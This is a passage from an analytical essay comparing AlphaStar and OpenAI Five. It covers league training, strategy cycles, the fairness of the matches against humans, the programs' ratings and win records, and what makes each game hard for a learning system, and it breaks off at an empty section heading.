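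DeepMind's closest test of OpenAI's approach was the version that mixed self-play with games against past players and had no exploiters, although it played half its games against past players and OpenAI Five played only a fifth. In this small setting, it did clearly better than the version trained only against past players, and clearly worse than a league with exploiters. These results are reasonable support for both laboratories' choices. OpenAI was right to play most games against the latest version, and it might have gained from adding exploiters.

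Human data made a much larger difference than exploiters did. Without it, the agent was rated 149, below StarCraft II's "Very Easy" built-in opponent at 418. When the agent started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the rating that imitation had achieved alone. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised the rating by another 380. Human games apparently supplied much of the strategic variety that the agents would otherwise have had to discover.

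A program may still be able to learn StarCraft II from scratch, despite the low score without human data. DeepMind's test lasted a few days, while OpenAI Five, which also started from random play, had ten months of training and a detailed list of rewards to guide it.

DeepMind also checked whether the full league was cycling through the same strategies instead of improving. The main agents improved against 17 strategies they had not trained with, while the main exploiters became less successful against the main agents. The Nash distribution, the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit, gave most of its weight to recent players. One player that joined on day 20 had dropped out of the mixture five days later because newer agents had completely overtaken it. These results are consistent with steady progress, but without an equally long run of plain self-play, it is hard to say how much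 of that progress was due to the exploiters.

### Three million cycles

DeepMind then counted the league's rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included at least one exploiter, while about 200 consisted only of main agents.

The first number is large partly because a league of this size has so many sets of three players. *A-PSRO* (2023) reports 888 players in the table of results, which it uses as a test case. They form about 116 million sets of three, of which about 2.6% are cycles. Cycles make up a much smaller share among main agents. DeepMind's reported training speed implies at least 140 saved copies of the main agents, which would form about 450,000 sets of three. Fewer than one in 2,000 of those would be a cycle.

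The exploiters' cycles are partly a product of the training method, because an agent trained only to beat particular opponents is very likely to be part of a cycle. The figures show that StarCraft II has many specialised strategies that beat each other in cycles, and that agents trained to handle all of those strategies can mostly be ranked by strength.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy share this pattern. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many strategies at that strength beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, wide in the middle, where many different styles each have a weakness, and narrower again towards the best strategies.

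A population helps because it can stop training from going in circles. Suppose a game is made of layers, where every strategy beats everything in the layers below and cycles exist only within a layer. Each round of training must find a new strategy that beats every member of the population, and that strategy then replaces one of them. With a population of one, as in self-play, training can circle within a layer forever. But if a layer consists of rock, paper and scissors and the population contains all three, nothing in that layer can beat them all, so the next strategy has to come from a higher layer. A population as large as the layer guarantees progress.

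In simulations based on tables of results from real games, Czarnecki and colleagues found that small populations kept cycling through the same strategies, while populations above a certain size nearly always reached the strongest one. They also argue that a program with a better starting point needs a less elaborate population, because it starts at a skill level where fewer strategies beat one another in cycles. Imitating humans is one way to get such a start.

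Their mathematics covers both StarCraft and Dota 2, but it doesn't show which has more cycles. They prove that if each player can send the other n bits of information before the winner is decided, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down). In the proof, each player first uses its moves to signal which strategy it is playing. Both players then follow a shared table that specifies which strategy should win. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of this length.

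For StarCraft, Dota and Quake alike, the paper allows one bit per action, 60 actions per second and ten minutes of play:

$$60 \times 60 \times 10 = 36{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

Dota 2 and StarCraft II run at fewer than 60 steps per second, but even a third of that rate would imply an extremely long cycle. The calculation treats the two games identically, and no sensible player would use the strategies it describes. It shows that both games contain vast numbers of cycles among mediocre strategies, but it doesn't show how many a good player will meet.

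The paper's data cannot settle the comparison either. Its StarCraft results come from AlphaStar's own league, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that these results reflect how DeepMind created the agents more than the structure of StarCraft. The paper has no corresponding data for Dota 2. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is simply better. Successive versions of OpenAI Five could likewise have seemed to improve steadily because none of them had found a strategy that beat newer versions but lost to older ones.

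### What later research says about populations

When DeepMind built its league, many researchers believed that plain self-play was unreliable in games with hidden information, a belief that recent results have weakened. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven algorithms on five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The study measured *exploitability*, or how much a perfect opponent could win against the trained policy. Across 7,000 training runs, the methods based on fictitious play and on growing populations did not beat well-tuned self-play with standard algorithms, including PPO, which OpenAI used.

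One likely reason is the *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping the policy somewhat random. In rock-paper-scissors, a strong enough bonus pulls the policy towards playing each move a third of the time and stops it from jumping between moves. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons set this bonus too low for self-play. OpenAI Five also used one, and Berner and colleagues found that both lower and higher settings slowed early training.

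These games are tiny compared with StarCraft II, and Rudolph and colleagues emphasise that four of the five are similar. They tested PSRO, a population method that Vinyals and colleagues describe as related to the league, but did not test the league itself. Self-play has since succeeded in larger games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, which combined self-play with search during the game and beat the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

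*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides the closest comparison to StarCraft II. Generals.io is a simpler real-time strategy game in which two players expand across a grid under fog of war and try to capture each other's base. The paper's program started from random play, received a reward based only on whether it won or lost, and trained only against its current version. After seven days on four graphics processors, it was strong enough to lead the public rankings for ten weeks in a row, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

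The program had no pool of past opponents, but in its matches Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. After the early part of training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest version by a mean of 65 rating points. They suggest that it preserves ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer meets. If they are right, averaging provides some of the benefit of a league with almost no extra computation.

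Populations still do better in some settings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a fighting game, league training and PSRO clearly outperformed fictitious self-play and methods without a population, but the league needed about 700 million steps and PSRO about 250 million. The program in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raced its own past versions 75% of the time and a fixed set of 20 other policies the rest of the time, to expose it to driving styles that self-play would not produce. Prioritised fictitious self-play is also still used. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (October 2026) applies it to a small strategy game.

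Variety among teammates is a separate matter from variety among opponents. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) rotated different kinds of teammates through training in a cooperative task and found no significant improvement over a simpler method.

This work makes it more plausible that well-tuned self-play could have taken AlphaStar further than DeepMind expected. But none of it tests this idea on the full game of StarCraft II, where an agent has to find complicated strategies before it can learn to counter them.

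### Does the league show that StarCraft is strategically richer?

DeepMind's results with the league give some reason to think that cycles of strategies matter more in StarCraft than in Dota 2. DeepMind found many strategies that beat each other in cycles, and its agents became stronger when they trained against exploiters. Irpan points out that StarCraft players start with their plans hidden, which might explain the difference.

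The spinning-top argument also gives a weak reason to think that StarCraft has a wider top than Dota 2, meaning more strategies that beat one another in cycles. AlphaStar started from human play, which should have reduced its need for a population, yet it used a far more elaborate one than OpenAI Five, which started from scratch. This inference assumes that both laboratories made training only as complex as it needed to be.

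But that assumption is doubtful. DeepMind was already researching populations of agents, and Wojciech Czarnecki and Max Jaderberg worked on both AlphaStar and the theory by Balduzzi and colleagues. OpenAI Five kept improving as OpenAI scaled up training, so OpenAI had little reason to build a league. OpenAI's rewards also steered the program towards sensible play. Limiting the game to 17 heroes excluded most of the strategies that Dota 2 allows, so the version OpenAI Five mastered may have had less strategic variety than the one people play.

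OpenAI Five succeeded without exploiters, but the 29 teams that beat it in public may have found weaknesses that an exploiter would have exposed during training. DeepMind's experiments are good evidence that exploiters help in StarCraft II, but without similar experiments in Dota 2, they are weak evidence that StarCraft II is the richer game. One informative test would be to freeze OpenAI Five, train a single exploiter against it, and measure how long the exploiter takes to start winning.

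## How fair were the matches against humans, and what did they show?

Neither program played under fully human conditions, though AlphaStar Final came closer than OpenAI Five or the 2018 AlphaStar. In its restricted version of Dota 2, OpenAI Five was probably stronger than the professional teams it played from October 2018 on. AlphaStar Final was about as strong as a solid professional but weaker than the best players.

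### What the programs could see and do

Vinyals and colleagues point out that people have never agreed on what makes a real-time match between a human and a computer fair. The table compares the conditions of OpenAI Five's match against OG and AlphaStar Final's games on Battle.net. OpenAI Five also had only 17 heroes to choose from, and AlphaStar Final played on only four maps.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar Final | A human player |
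|---|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Data on everything its team can see, all at once | Full data only for the area under its camera, and a rough overview of the rest | One screen at a time, and a small overview map |
| Reaction time | 167–267 ms | About 110 ms, plus a wait that it chooses itself (370 ms on average) | About 250 ms in laboratory tests |
| Limit on actions | One per hero every 133 ms | 22 in any five seconds | None, but StarCraft professionals peak at about 600 a minute |
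| Scripted parts | Buying items, improving abilities, choosing which items to keep at hand, flying the courier | None | None |
| Missing from the game | Four items and power-ups that let a hero control several units | Nothing | The same as for the program |

OpenAI Five took between 167 and 267 milliseconds to react to an event, or 217 on average. The game ran at 30 frames per second, and the program received an observation every four frames. The game kept running while the network computed, so each action took effect four frames after the observation. If something happened one frame before an observation, the program could respond five frames after the event. If it happened just after an observation, the response took eight frames.

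The human figure of 250 milliseconds comes from laboratory tests in which a person waits for one known signal. A Dota 2 player has to notice an event in the middle of a fight, choose a response and move the mouse to the right target, which Berner and colleagues accept probably takes longer. OpenAI Five's 217 milliseconds covered all of these steps and stayed the same however much was happening in the game.

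The difference was visible in the August 2018 match, when one of the human players chose Axe, a hero who can jump into the middle of the enemy team and force nearby heroes to attack him. Whenever he jumped within range, OpenAI Five instantly disabled him with the Hex spell, which made the tactic useless. Irpan writes that nobody would expect people to do this consistently. After the match against OG, Irpan thought the reactions had become more believable, like those of a player with very good mechanics.

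OpenAI Five also received exact numbers that a person has to estimate or look up, such as each visible unit's health over the last 16 observations and the time until an incoming projectile would land. Berner and colleagues do not think such differences gave the program a significant advantage, but they report no test of this. DeepMind ran a similar test in StarCraft II, and AlphaStar performed worse with a camera than without one. The effect may be smaller in Dota 2, where each player has one hero to watch instead of an army and several bases.

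The scripts helped the program by giving it less to handle, but hurt it by tying it to fixed purchases. A hero can use six items at a time and carry three more in a backpack, and a simple rule kept roughly the most valuable ones ready to use. Other rules flew the courier to and from the shop. Human players have to do both jobs while fighting.

The four missing items and power-ups were the Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon. OG also had to play without them, and its players could not use their knowledge of the other 100 heroes. OpenAI Five had trained in this version of Dota 2, which was unfamiliar to OG.

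### The dispute over AlphaStar's speed

Professional StarCraft players measure their speed in *actions per minute*, or APM. When DeepMind broadcast AlphaStar's first victories in January 2019, it said that the program averaged about 280 APM, fewer than professionals do. DeepMind had capped the program's speed after consulting professionals. Irpan gives the limits as 600 APM over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. But viewers spotted bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM.

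A cap on the five-second average does not prevent shorter bursts. A limit of 600 APM allows 50 actions in five seconds, and a program that takes all 50 in the first two seconds is acting at 1,500 APM during that time. Blizzard's counter also registers some single commands as several actions, which raised the displayed figures further.

Comparing averages was misleading too, because many of a professional's actions have no effect. Korzekwa, who analysed the games for the research group AI Impacts, cites the second game against MaNa. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa 270, while their peak rates over five seconds were 495 and 615. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in the battle that probably won the game, when it moved its units precisely, picked out vulnerable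 targets and disabled parts of MaNa's army with special abilities.

Korzekwa then measured how fast people act in battle, using 15 recorded games between professionals. He looked for players StarCraft fans had named as exceptionally fast.

| Fastest five seconds | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside battle, typical | 550–600 |
| Professionals in battle, typical | 200–350 |
| Professionals in battle, lowest peak for a winner | 215 |
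| AlphaStar in battle, lowest peak in a win over MaNa | Just under 500 |

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute over five seconds of battle on 14 occasions. Korzekwa could not find a professional who clearly exceeded 450 in battle, after excluding repeated clicks and orders to the player's base. He concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed. His figures are rough because he judged by eye which actions belonged to a battle, and his software misplaced some events by a few seconds. These errors are probably too small to explain the gap between AlphaStar and the professionals.

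On 29 January, five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a clarification to its chart of the players' speeds. It said TLO's figures looked so high because of how he had set up his keyboard controls. It also conceded the critics' main point, that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions, the ones that win battles, were sometimes faster than either professional's.

Speed alone had not been enough for earlier StarCraft programs, however. Some could perform tens of thousands of actions per minute, but Vinyals and colleagues report that none had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur. AlphaStar also had to judge when to fight and when to retreat, and Irpan was impressed by how well it did so. He thinks people were angry because DeepMind had said the program acted within human limits, which implied a fair fight, and they then watched it do things no human can do. The December matches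 are good evidence that AlphaStar could play a whole game well, but weak evidence that it made better decisions than professionals.

### Stricter rules for AlphaStar Final

For AlphaStar Final, DeepMind introduced a camera view and tighter speed limits, which it worked out with TLO. The program could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and moving the camera counted as one. One action can combine choosing units, giving an order and picking a target, so the game's APM counter may count it as up to three. Even so, AlphaStar Final averaged 200 to 259 APM on Battle.net, depending on its race, while human players averaged 234 to 317.

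AlphaStar reacted more slowly than OpenAI Five on average. AlphaStar Final took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act, and it also set how long to wait before the next observation. If every wait had lasted the average 370 milliseconds, an unexpected event would typically have come halfway through, and the program would have reacted after about 185 + 110 = 295 milliseconds. The real average must have been longer, because the waits varied and more events fall within long waits than short ones. But AlphaStar could set short waits during a fight, when fast reactions matter most.

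AlphaStar Final kept some advantages over people. It could select any group of its own units anywhere on the map, and its inputs included details that people have to work out or remember, such as how soon an enemy unit could attack again. It targeted less accurately than a person because it picked targets from a fixed grid that was relatively coarse within the camera view. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it did not seem to exploit its extra abilities, because it had learned from human games.

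TLO wrote in a statement for the *Nature* paper that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that it did not always catch everything when he did several things at once. He knew the program well, but he had joined the project by then and is one of the paper's authors. Korzekwa offers more independent evidence. In the summer of 2019, players began to share recordings of games in which they thought they had played AlphaStar, and Korzekwa examined some of them. AlphaStar's speed in those games peaked at 380 actions per minute, and the peak did not occur during battles.

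The speed limits may have improved AlphaStar's strategy. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, TLO calls its earlier style "a little bit degenerate", because it often favoured one type of unit and won with a single perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies soon after DeepMind restricted its speed. In DeepMind's experiments, loosening the speed limit in training lowered AlphaStar's rating, possibly because training then improved its control of units more than its range of strategies. A much tighter limit also lowered the rating, so AlphaStar still depended on speed to some extent.

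### Ten wins and a loss

Of the 2018 AlphaStar's ten wins, the five against MaNa are more informative than the five against TLO because MaNa specialises in Protoss. TLO is a Zerg professional who had to play Protoss, so his losses are weak evidence of how the program would have done against him at his best.

A side with a 55% chance of winning each game would win five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). MaNa's five straight losses are therefore good evidence that the agents he faced were, as a group, at least his equals. But he was meeting each of them for the first time, and they could see the whole map and act faster than he could.

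DeepMind then tested a new agent that used a camera view, and MaNa beat it. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* combines all 11 games, but one reader objected that the version without a camera had gone 10–0 and the version with one had gone 0–1. Separating the records is better, though a single loss is too little to measure the camera version's strength.

Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training mattered most. The new agent seemed less willing to split its army between distant parts of the map, and agents with about as much training had lost 94% of their internal games against the ones that beat MaNa. He also considers a third explanation, that the weakness had always been there and MaNa needed a few games to find it. The games from the summer of 2019 make this more plausible than it looked in January, because a much more developed program still blocked itself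 into its own base with buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with tactics that were not working.

### AlphaStar Final's rating

Battle.net gives each player a *match-making rating*, or MMR, and pairs people with similar ratings. DeepMind calculated AlphaStar Final's ratings using Blizzard's own statistical model. In its simplified form, the probability that a player with rating r beats an opponent with rating s is:

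$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-s}{568}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives a player a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and 84% when the player is 568 points ahead. DeepMind chose the rating that made AlphaStar's results most likely, given the strength of its opponents. As a check, Vinyals and colleagues applied the method to TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334, compared with the 6,336 that Battle.net reported.

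AlphaStar Final played only 30 games with each race. The margins in the table are rough 95% ranges, calculated as if all of an agent's opponents were equally strong. The last column shows the formula's result for a professional rated 6,800.

| Race | Games won | Rating | Approximate margin | Chance of beating a 6,800 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | ±300 | 18% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | ±260 | 9% |
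| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | ±260 | 4% |

For Protoss, the gap is 525 points, which gives AlphaStar about an 18% chance of winning a single game (Φ(−525/568) = Φ(−0.92) ≈ 0.18) and about a 4% chance of winning a best-of-five match. Given the margin of error in its rating, its true chance in a single game could be anywhere from 7% to 35%. Against TLO playing his own race, the Protoss agent would have won about 46% of games.

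The Terran and Zerg agents won the same number of games, but the Terran agent was rated higher because its opponents were stronger. The small samples make finer comparisons unreliable. For instance, the Protoss agent won all its games against Terran players, but it played only four.

AlphaStar played against only those players who had opted in to the experiment. Most players on the European server did, and the rating model adjusts for the strength of each opponent, so the restriction probably had little effect on the result.

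DeepMind's paper reports no series between AlphaStar Final and a leading professional. AlphaStar's Terran agent lost to Serral in the game where it kept preparing for an early attack, but one game is weak evidence of the gap between them. The ratings are better evidence, and they put AlphaStar Final below the top players. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, said after the paper came out that DeepMind might stop there instead of trying to match the very best players.

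### OpenAI Five against professional teams

OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 and then won every professional game on OpenAI's list of major matches.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team including former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 2018, The International | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| August 2018, The International | Chinese stars | 0–1 |
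| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

In a private match against Team Secret two weeks before The International, OpenAI Five won the first game in 17 minutes but lost the next two, which lasted 49 and 39 minutes. At The International it lost both its games, after 52 and 46 minutes. Berner and colleagues write that the team suspected before the event that the program was not as good as the best humans. In the last few days, the team adjusted the training settings by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement, but later concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings.

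OpenAI attributes the turnaround mainly to training. The program that beat OG was trained with eight times as much computing power as the one that lost in August, and it won 99.9% of its games against that earlier version. This figure makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was, because OpenAI ran the test on a newer version of Dota 2, which the August program had never played.

The 2–0 win over OG proves little on its own. A team that wins 22% of its games will win two in a row about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so the result would not be very surprising even if OG had been much the stronger team. OG was also not clearly the best team in the world at the time. It had won the championship the previous August, but Irpan notes that one ranking based on tournament results placed it 11th in April.

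The four matches from October to April are much stronger evidence. OpenAI Five won all 12 games, and a side with a 78% chance of winning each game would do that only about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The calculation assumes a constant chance of winning, but OpenAI Five was still improving and the four teams differed in strength. Two of the games were mirror matches, and ten of the 12 took place in private. Still, 12 straight wins make it very likely that OpenAI Five was better than these teams in the version of the game they played. But each team played only two to four games against it, which left little time to learn its habits.

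### The public games

In OpenAI Five Arena, the public event that followed the OG match, the program won 7,215 of its 7,257 competitive games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams.

Many of those wins were games that the human team had abandoned. People often left when they were losing, and some left straight after an unfavourable draft. OpenAI Five never abandoned a game, so OpenAI counted all of these as wins for the program. There were 3,140 of them, and without them the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses:

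$$\frac{4{,}075}{4{,}075+42} = \frac{4{,}075}{4{,}117} \approx 99.0\%$$

Excluding abandoned games lowers OpenAI Five's win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%, but nearly doubles its loss rate, from 0.6% to 1.0%. The true win rate is probably between the two figures, because OpenAI Five would have won most of the abandoned games, but some teams left for technical or personal reasons.

Both laboratories' papers also describe OpenAI Five's result inaccurately in places. Berner and colleagues write at one point that it defeated 99.4% of human players, and Vinyals and colleagues likewise refer to 99.4% of online players, but the figure is the share of games it won. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 beat it at least once, so 99.1% never did.

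### Why 99.8% and 99.4% are not comparable

DeepMind ranked AlphaStar Final "above 99.8% of ranked players". Those players were the roughly 90,000 people who had played recently enough to have a league place on the European server, so the top 0.2% would be about 180 people. OpenAI's 99.4% is a win rate, not a ranking, and it depends heavily on who chose to play.

AlphaStar Final ranked above 99.8% of players but won 61 of its 90 games, or 68%, because Battle.net matches strong players with one another. It would have won far more often against randomly chosen opponents. By Blizzard's formula, the Protoss agent would almost never lose to a player rated 3,500, a rating high enough for the top 22%.

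OpenAI Five's win rate would likewise have been lower if OpenAI had admitted only professional teams. The public event did not rank OpenAI Five, so the two percentages cannot show which program was further ahead of human players. OpenAI Five's results against professional teams and AlphaStar Final's rating are a better basis for comparison, and they favour OpenAI Five, although it played the more restricted game.

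### Could people learn to beat them?

OpenAI held the public event partly to find out whether people could exploit OpenAI Five. Visitors to The International in 2017 had already found several unusual tricks that worked against its one-against-one program. Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick against OpenAI Five too, because so many people would try.

Most of the people who beat OpenAI Five were very good players. GamesBeat counts 115 of them, with an average Dota 2 rating of 6,500. According to OpenAI, a rating of 5,000 is already around the 95th percentile. Engadget reports that one team won ten of the 42 games that humans won. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32, so at least 24 of them won only once.

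Ten wins by one team can hardly have been luck. The event lasted 78 hours, long enough for only about 234 games even if the team played 20-minute games without a break. At the overall win rate of about 1%, it would have won two or three. Either the team was far stronger than the others or it had found a tactic that worked repeatedly. OpenAI's paper does not describe the winning teams' tactics, so it is unclear which. A tactic that other teams could copy would be a much more serious weakness than occasional losses to an exceptional team.

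Most participants had little time to look for such a tactic. GamesBeat reports that players spent an average of two and a half hours on the event, enough for three or four games, though one person played for nearly 30 hours. OpenAI retired the program from competition afterwards, so nobody could practise against it for longer. The event shows that OpenAI Five was hard to beat over a long weekend, but not how it would have fared against a professional team with a month to prepare.

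AlphaStar's games on Battle.net tested exploitation even less, because its opponents did not know whom they were playing. The rating reflects an average. If a share qₛ of opponents use strategy s, and AlphaStar beats that strategy with probability wₛ, its overall win rate is:

$$\bar{w} = \sum_s q_s w_s$$

Exploitation depends instead on the smallest wₛ, the program's win rate against the most effective strategy. Suppose AlphaStar normally wins 68% of its games but always loses to one trick, which 2% of opponents use. Its win rate falls to 0.98 × 68% ≈ 67%, a drop too small to detect in 30 games. Someone who knew the trick would win every game they played against AlphaStar.

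Some players worked out that their opponent was AlphaStar. Korzekwa says the Dutch streamer Lowko became suspicious near the end of a game he was winning, when his opponent lifted its buildings into the air and dropped workers into his base to fight. The recording showed that the opponent had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that almost every strong player uses to select units. But a player who had spotted AlphaStar's habits could not ask for a rematch.

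DeepMind was concerned that AlphaStar's rating would be less accurate if opponents recognized the program. It stopped an earlier round of testing, in which the rating was still rising, because the program had lost its anonymity after 50 games. For the final round, it spread the games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to identify. This kept the rating closer to what an unknown human player would have earned, but it also prevented people from playing AlphaStar repeatedly to search for a weakness, as OpenAI had invited them to do with OpenAI Five in its public event.

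## Which game is harder for a learning system?

StarCraft II is probably harder to learn from scratch by trial and error, because an untrained system's random actions almost never lead to anything useful. There is much less evidence for ranking the games by any other measure. The figures people usually cite, such as the number of possible actions, depend heavily on how each laboratory connected its program to the game.

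### Harder for whom?

How hard people find each game is a poor guide to how hard it is for a program. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, Vinyals suggested that people may find StarCraft more intuitive than Go because its units look real and move smoothly, and that the reverse may be true for machines.

For a learning system, a game's difficulty also depends on the algorithm. Ranking two games requires comparing how much practice the same algorithm needs to reach an equivalent skill in each, and the order may change with a different algorithm. In StarCraft II, for example, imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of human players, while a version trained without human games was still weaker than the easiest built-in opponent after a short training run.

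Years of practice are hard to compare between the two systems. DeepMind reports that each agent in AlphaStar's 2018 league played up to 200 years of StarCraft, while OpenAI reports about 45,000 years of play for OpenAI Five. But the AlphaStar agents started from human play, trained against hundreds of other agents and stopped at a different level of skill.

Another approach is to set s by human results, for instance as the skill needed to beat 99.8% of players. That standard depends on who plays the game. Between 500,000 and 1,000,000 people were playing Dota 2 at any given time from 2013 to 2019. Berner and colleagues report that its 2019 championship had the largest prize pool in esports, over $35 million. More players and more money probably raise the standard at the top, but nobody has a scale for measuring how much.

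Which game is harder also depends on what limits human players. Berner and colleagues treat reaction time as the main test of dexterity in Dota 2 and actions per minute as the main test in StarCraft, where a player commands many units. Irpan pointed out in a 2017 post, *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, that a faster StarCraft program can use its extra actions across a whole army, while a Dota player with one hero soon runs out of useful things to do. A fast, precise program can therefore climb StarCraft's rankings without better strategy, as the 2018 AlphaStar probably did to some extent.

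### Possible actions

The usual figures make both games look enormous next to board games.

| | Chess | Go | StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions per decision | About 35 | About 250 | About 10²⁶ | 8,000–80,000 per hero |
| Decisions per game | 80 | 150 | Over 1,000 | About 20,000 per hero |
| Numbers in each observation | About 1,000 | About 6,000 | Over 100,000 | About 16,000 per hero |

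AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, mainly because it can give an order to any subset of its units. Sixty units have 2⁶⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁸. Multiplying by the 65,536 points on the map that AlphaStar can target and by several hundred types of action gives about 10²⁵. Most of these choices are nearly the same. For example, sending 59 soldiers to a spot is much like sending 60. Vinyals and colleagues note that distinct actions can have similar or even identical results.

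An OpenAI Five hero chooses a type of action, a short delay, a unit to target and a position near that unit. These choices allow at most 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations, but most are unavailable at any given moment. In the two games against OG, a hero had an average of 8.1 types of action available. Berner and colleagues counted the available combinations in those games and found averages between 8,000 and 80,000, depending on the hero.

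On these figures AlphaStar had at least 10²¹ times as many choices. But that compares a whole side in StarCraft with a fifth of a side in Dota 2. If the five heroes count as one player, their choices multiply:

$$8{,}000^5 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{19} \qquad\qquad 80{,}000^5 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

A real team falls between the two extremes, because its heroes are not all at the same end of the range. AlphaStar's count is now between 30 times and 3 million times as large.

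Counting possible actions over the same length of time reverses the order. AlphaStar Final waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations, long enough for OpenAI Five's team to act almost three times. Even two rounds of team actions allow at least 10³⁹ combinations.

The designers' choices also change these numbers. OpenAI offered each hero four possible delays for timing its actions precisely, but the program never learned to use them. Removing the option would cut the team's count by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024 without changing its play. But OpenAI also let heroes aim at only 81 positions around a unit. A grid as fine as DeepMind's would multiply the team's count by up to 3 × 10¹⁴, making it much larger than AlphaStar's. In its announcement, DeepMind attributes the figure of 10²⁶ to "our parameterization of the game".

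Even an agreed count of possible actions would be a poor measure of difficulty. A game with 10²⁶ possible actions would be trivial if nearly all of them led to a win. Neither network has to evaluate every possible action, either, since each builds its action from several smaller choices.

### What the programs receive

Observation size is also a poor measure of difficulty. OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 numbers per hero, covering up to 189 units. AlphaStar receives a list of up to 512 units and other objects, plus a 128 × 128 map with seven kinds of information about each square. The map alone contains about 115,000 numbers, but neighbouring squares are usually alike, and a coarser grid would have reduced the total without making StarCraft any easier.

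One of OpenAI Five's inputs appears twice. OpenAI first supplied it in a crude form, later added a better version, and had to keep both because its surgery method could not remove inputs. Some other inputs make the task easier even though they make the observation larger. For example, the network receives the distance from its hero to each unit, which it could have calculated from their positions.

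### Long games and distant rewards

A Dota 2 game is 13 to 20 times as long as a StarCraft game in decisions, about six times as long in frames and four and a half times as long in minutes. OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions per game. Vinyals told the Lex Fridman Podcast that most of the human StarCraft games DeepMind used had only 1,000 to 1,500 actions, though the *Nature* paper describes thousands per game. The StarCraft count is low because AlphaStar observes the game only when it is about to act. If it had acted at every tick of the game's clock, 22 times a second, it would have made 13,200 decisions in a ten-minute game. OpenAI Five would have made 81,000 in a 45-minute game if it had acted on every frame.

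A long game is hard to learn when the benefits of some actions come much later. If the effects of every action showed within seconds, a 45-minute game would amount to many short ones in a row.

OpenAI tested how far ahead its program could usefully look by giving it longer horizons. It used an already skilled agent because it did not expect beginners to plan far ahead. The win rate kept rising up to the longest horizons tested, between six and twelve minutes, though each increase helped less.

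With a horizon of H, a reward t seconds away has a weight of approximately:

$$\gamma^{t/T} \approx e^{-t/H}$$

With a three-minute horizon, OpenAI Five gives a reward ten minutes away about 4% of the weight of an immediate one. That rises to about 19% with a six-minute horizon and 43% with a twelve-minute horizon. OpenAI Five makes about 5,400 decisions in twelve minutes, so the gains from longer horizons suggest that standard reinforcement learning can assign credit across thousands of decisions.

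OpenAI had not expected this. It wrote in its 2018 announcement that researchers, including its own, had generally believed long horizons "would require fundamentally new advances" (quoted in *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, a post on the forum LessWrong).

The experiment has limits. OpenAI Five received rewards throughout the game, so it never had to trace a win back to an opening move without feedback in between. The longest horizons were also unnecessary, since Rerun reached the same strength with a final horizon of six minutes as OpenAI Five did with 14.

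StarCraft may well have the harder credit-assignment problem despite its shorter games. AlphaStar's main reward came only at the end, and a choice of building in the second minute can decide a battle in the tenth. Vinyals said that working out what had won a game would have been really difficult with reinforcement learning alone, and that imitation let DeepMind avoid dealing with this directly. DeepMind reports no experiment with different horizons, so nobody can compare the two games on this point. OpenAI's experiment with horizons does show that Dota 2's length was less of an obstacle than one would expect from its number of decisions.

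### Finding good play by accident

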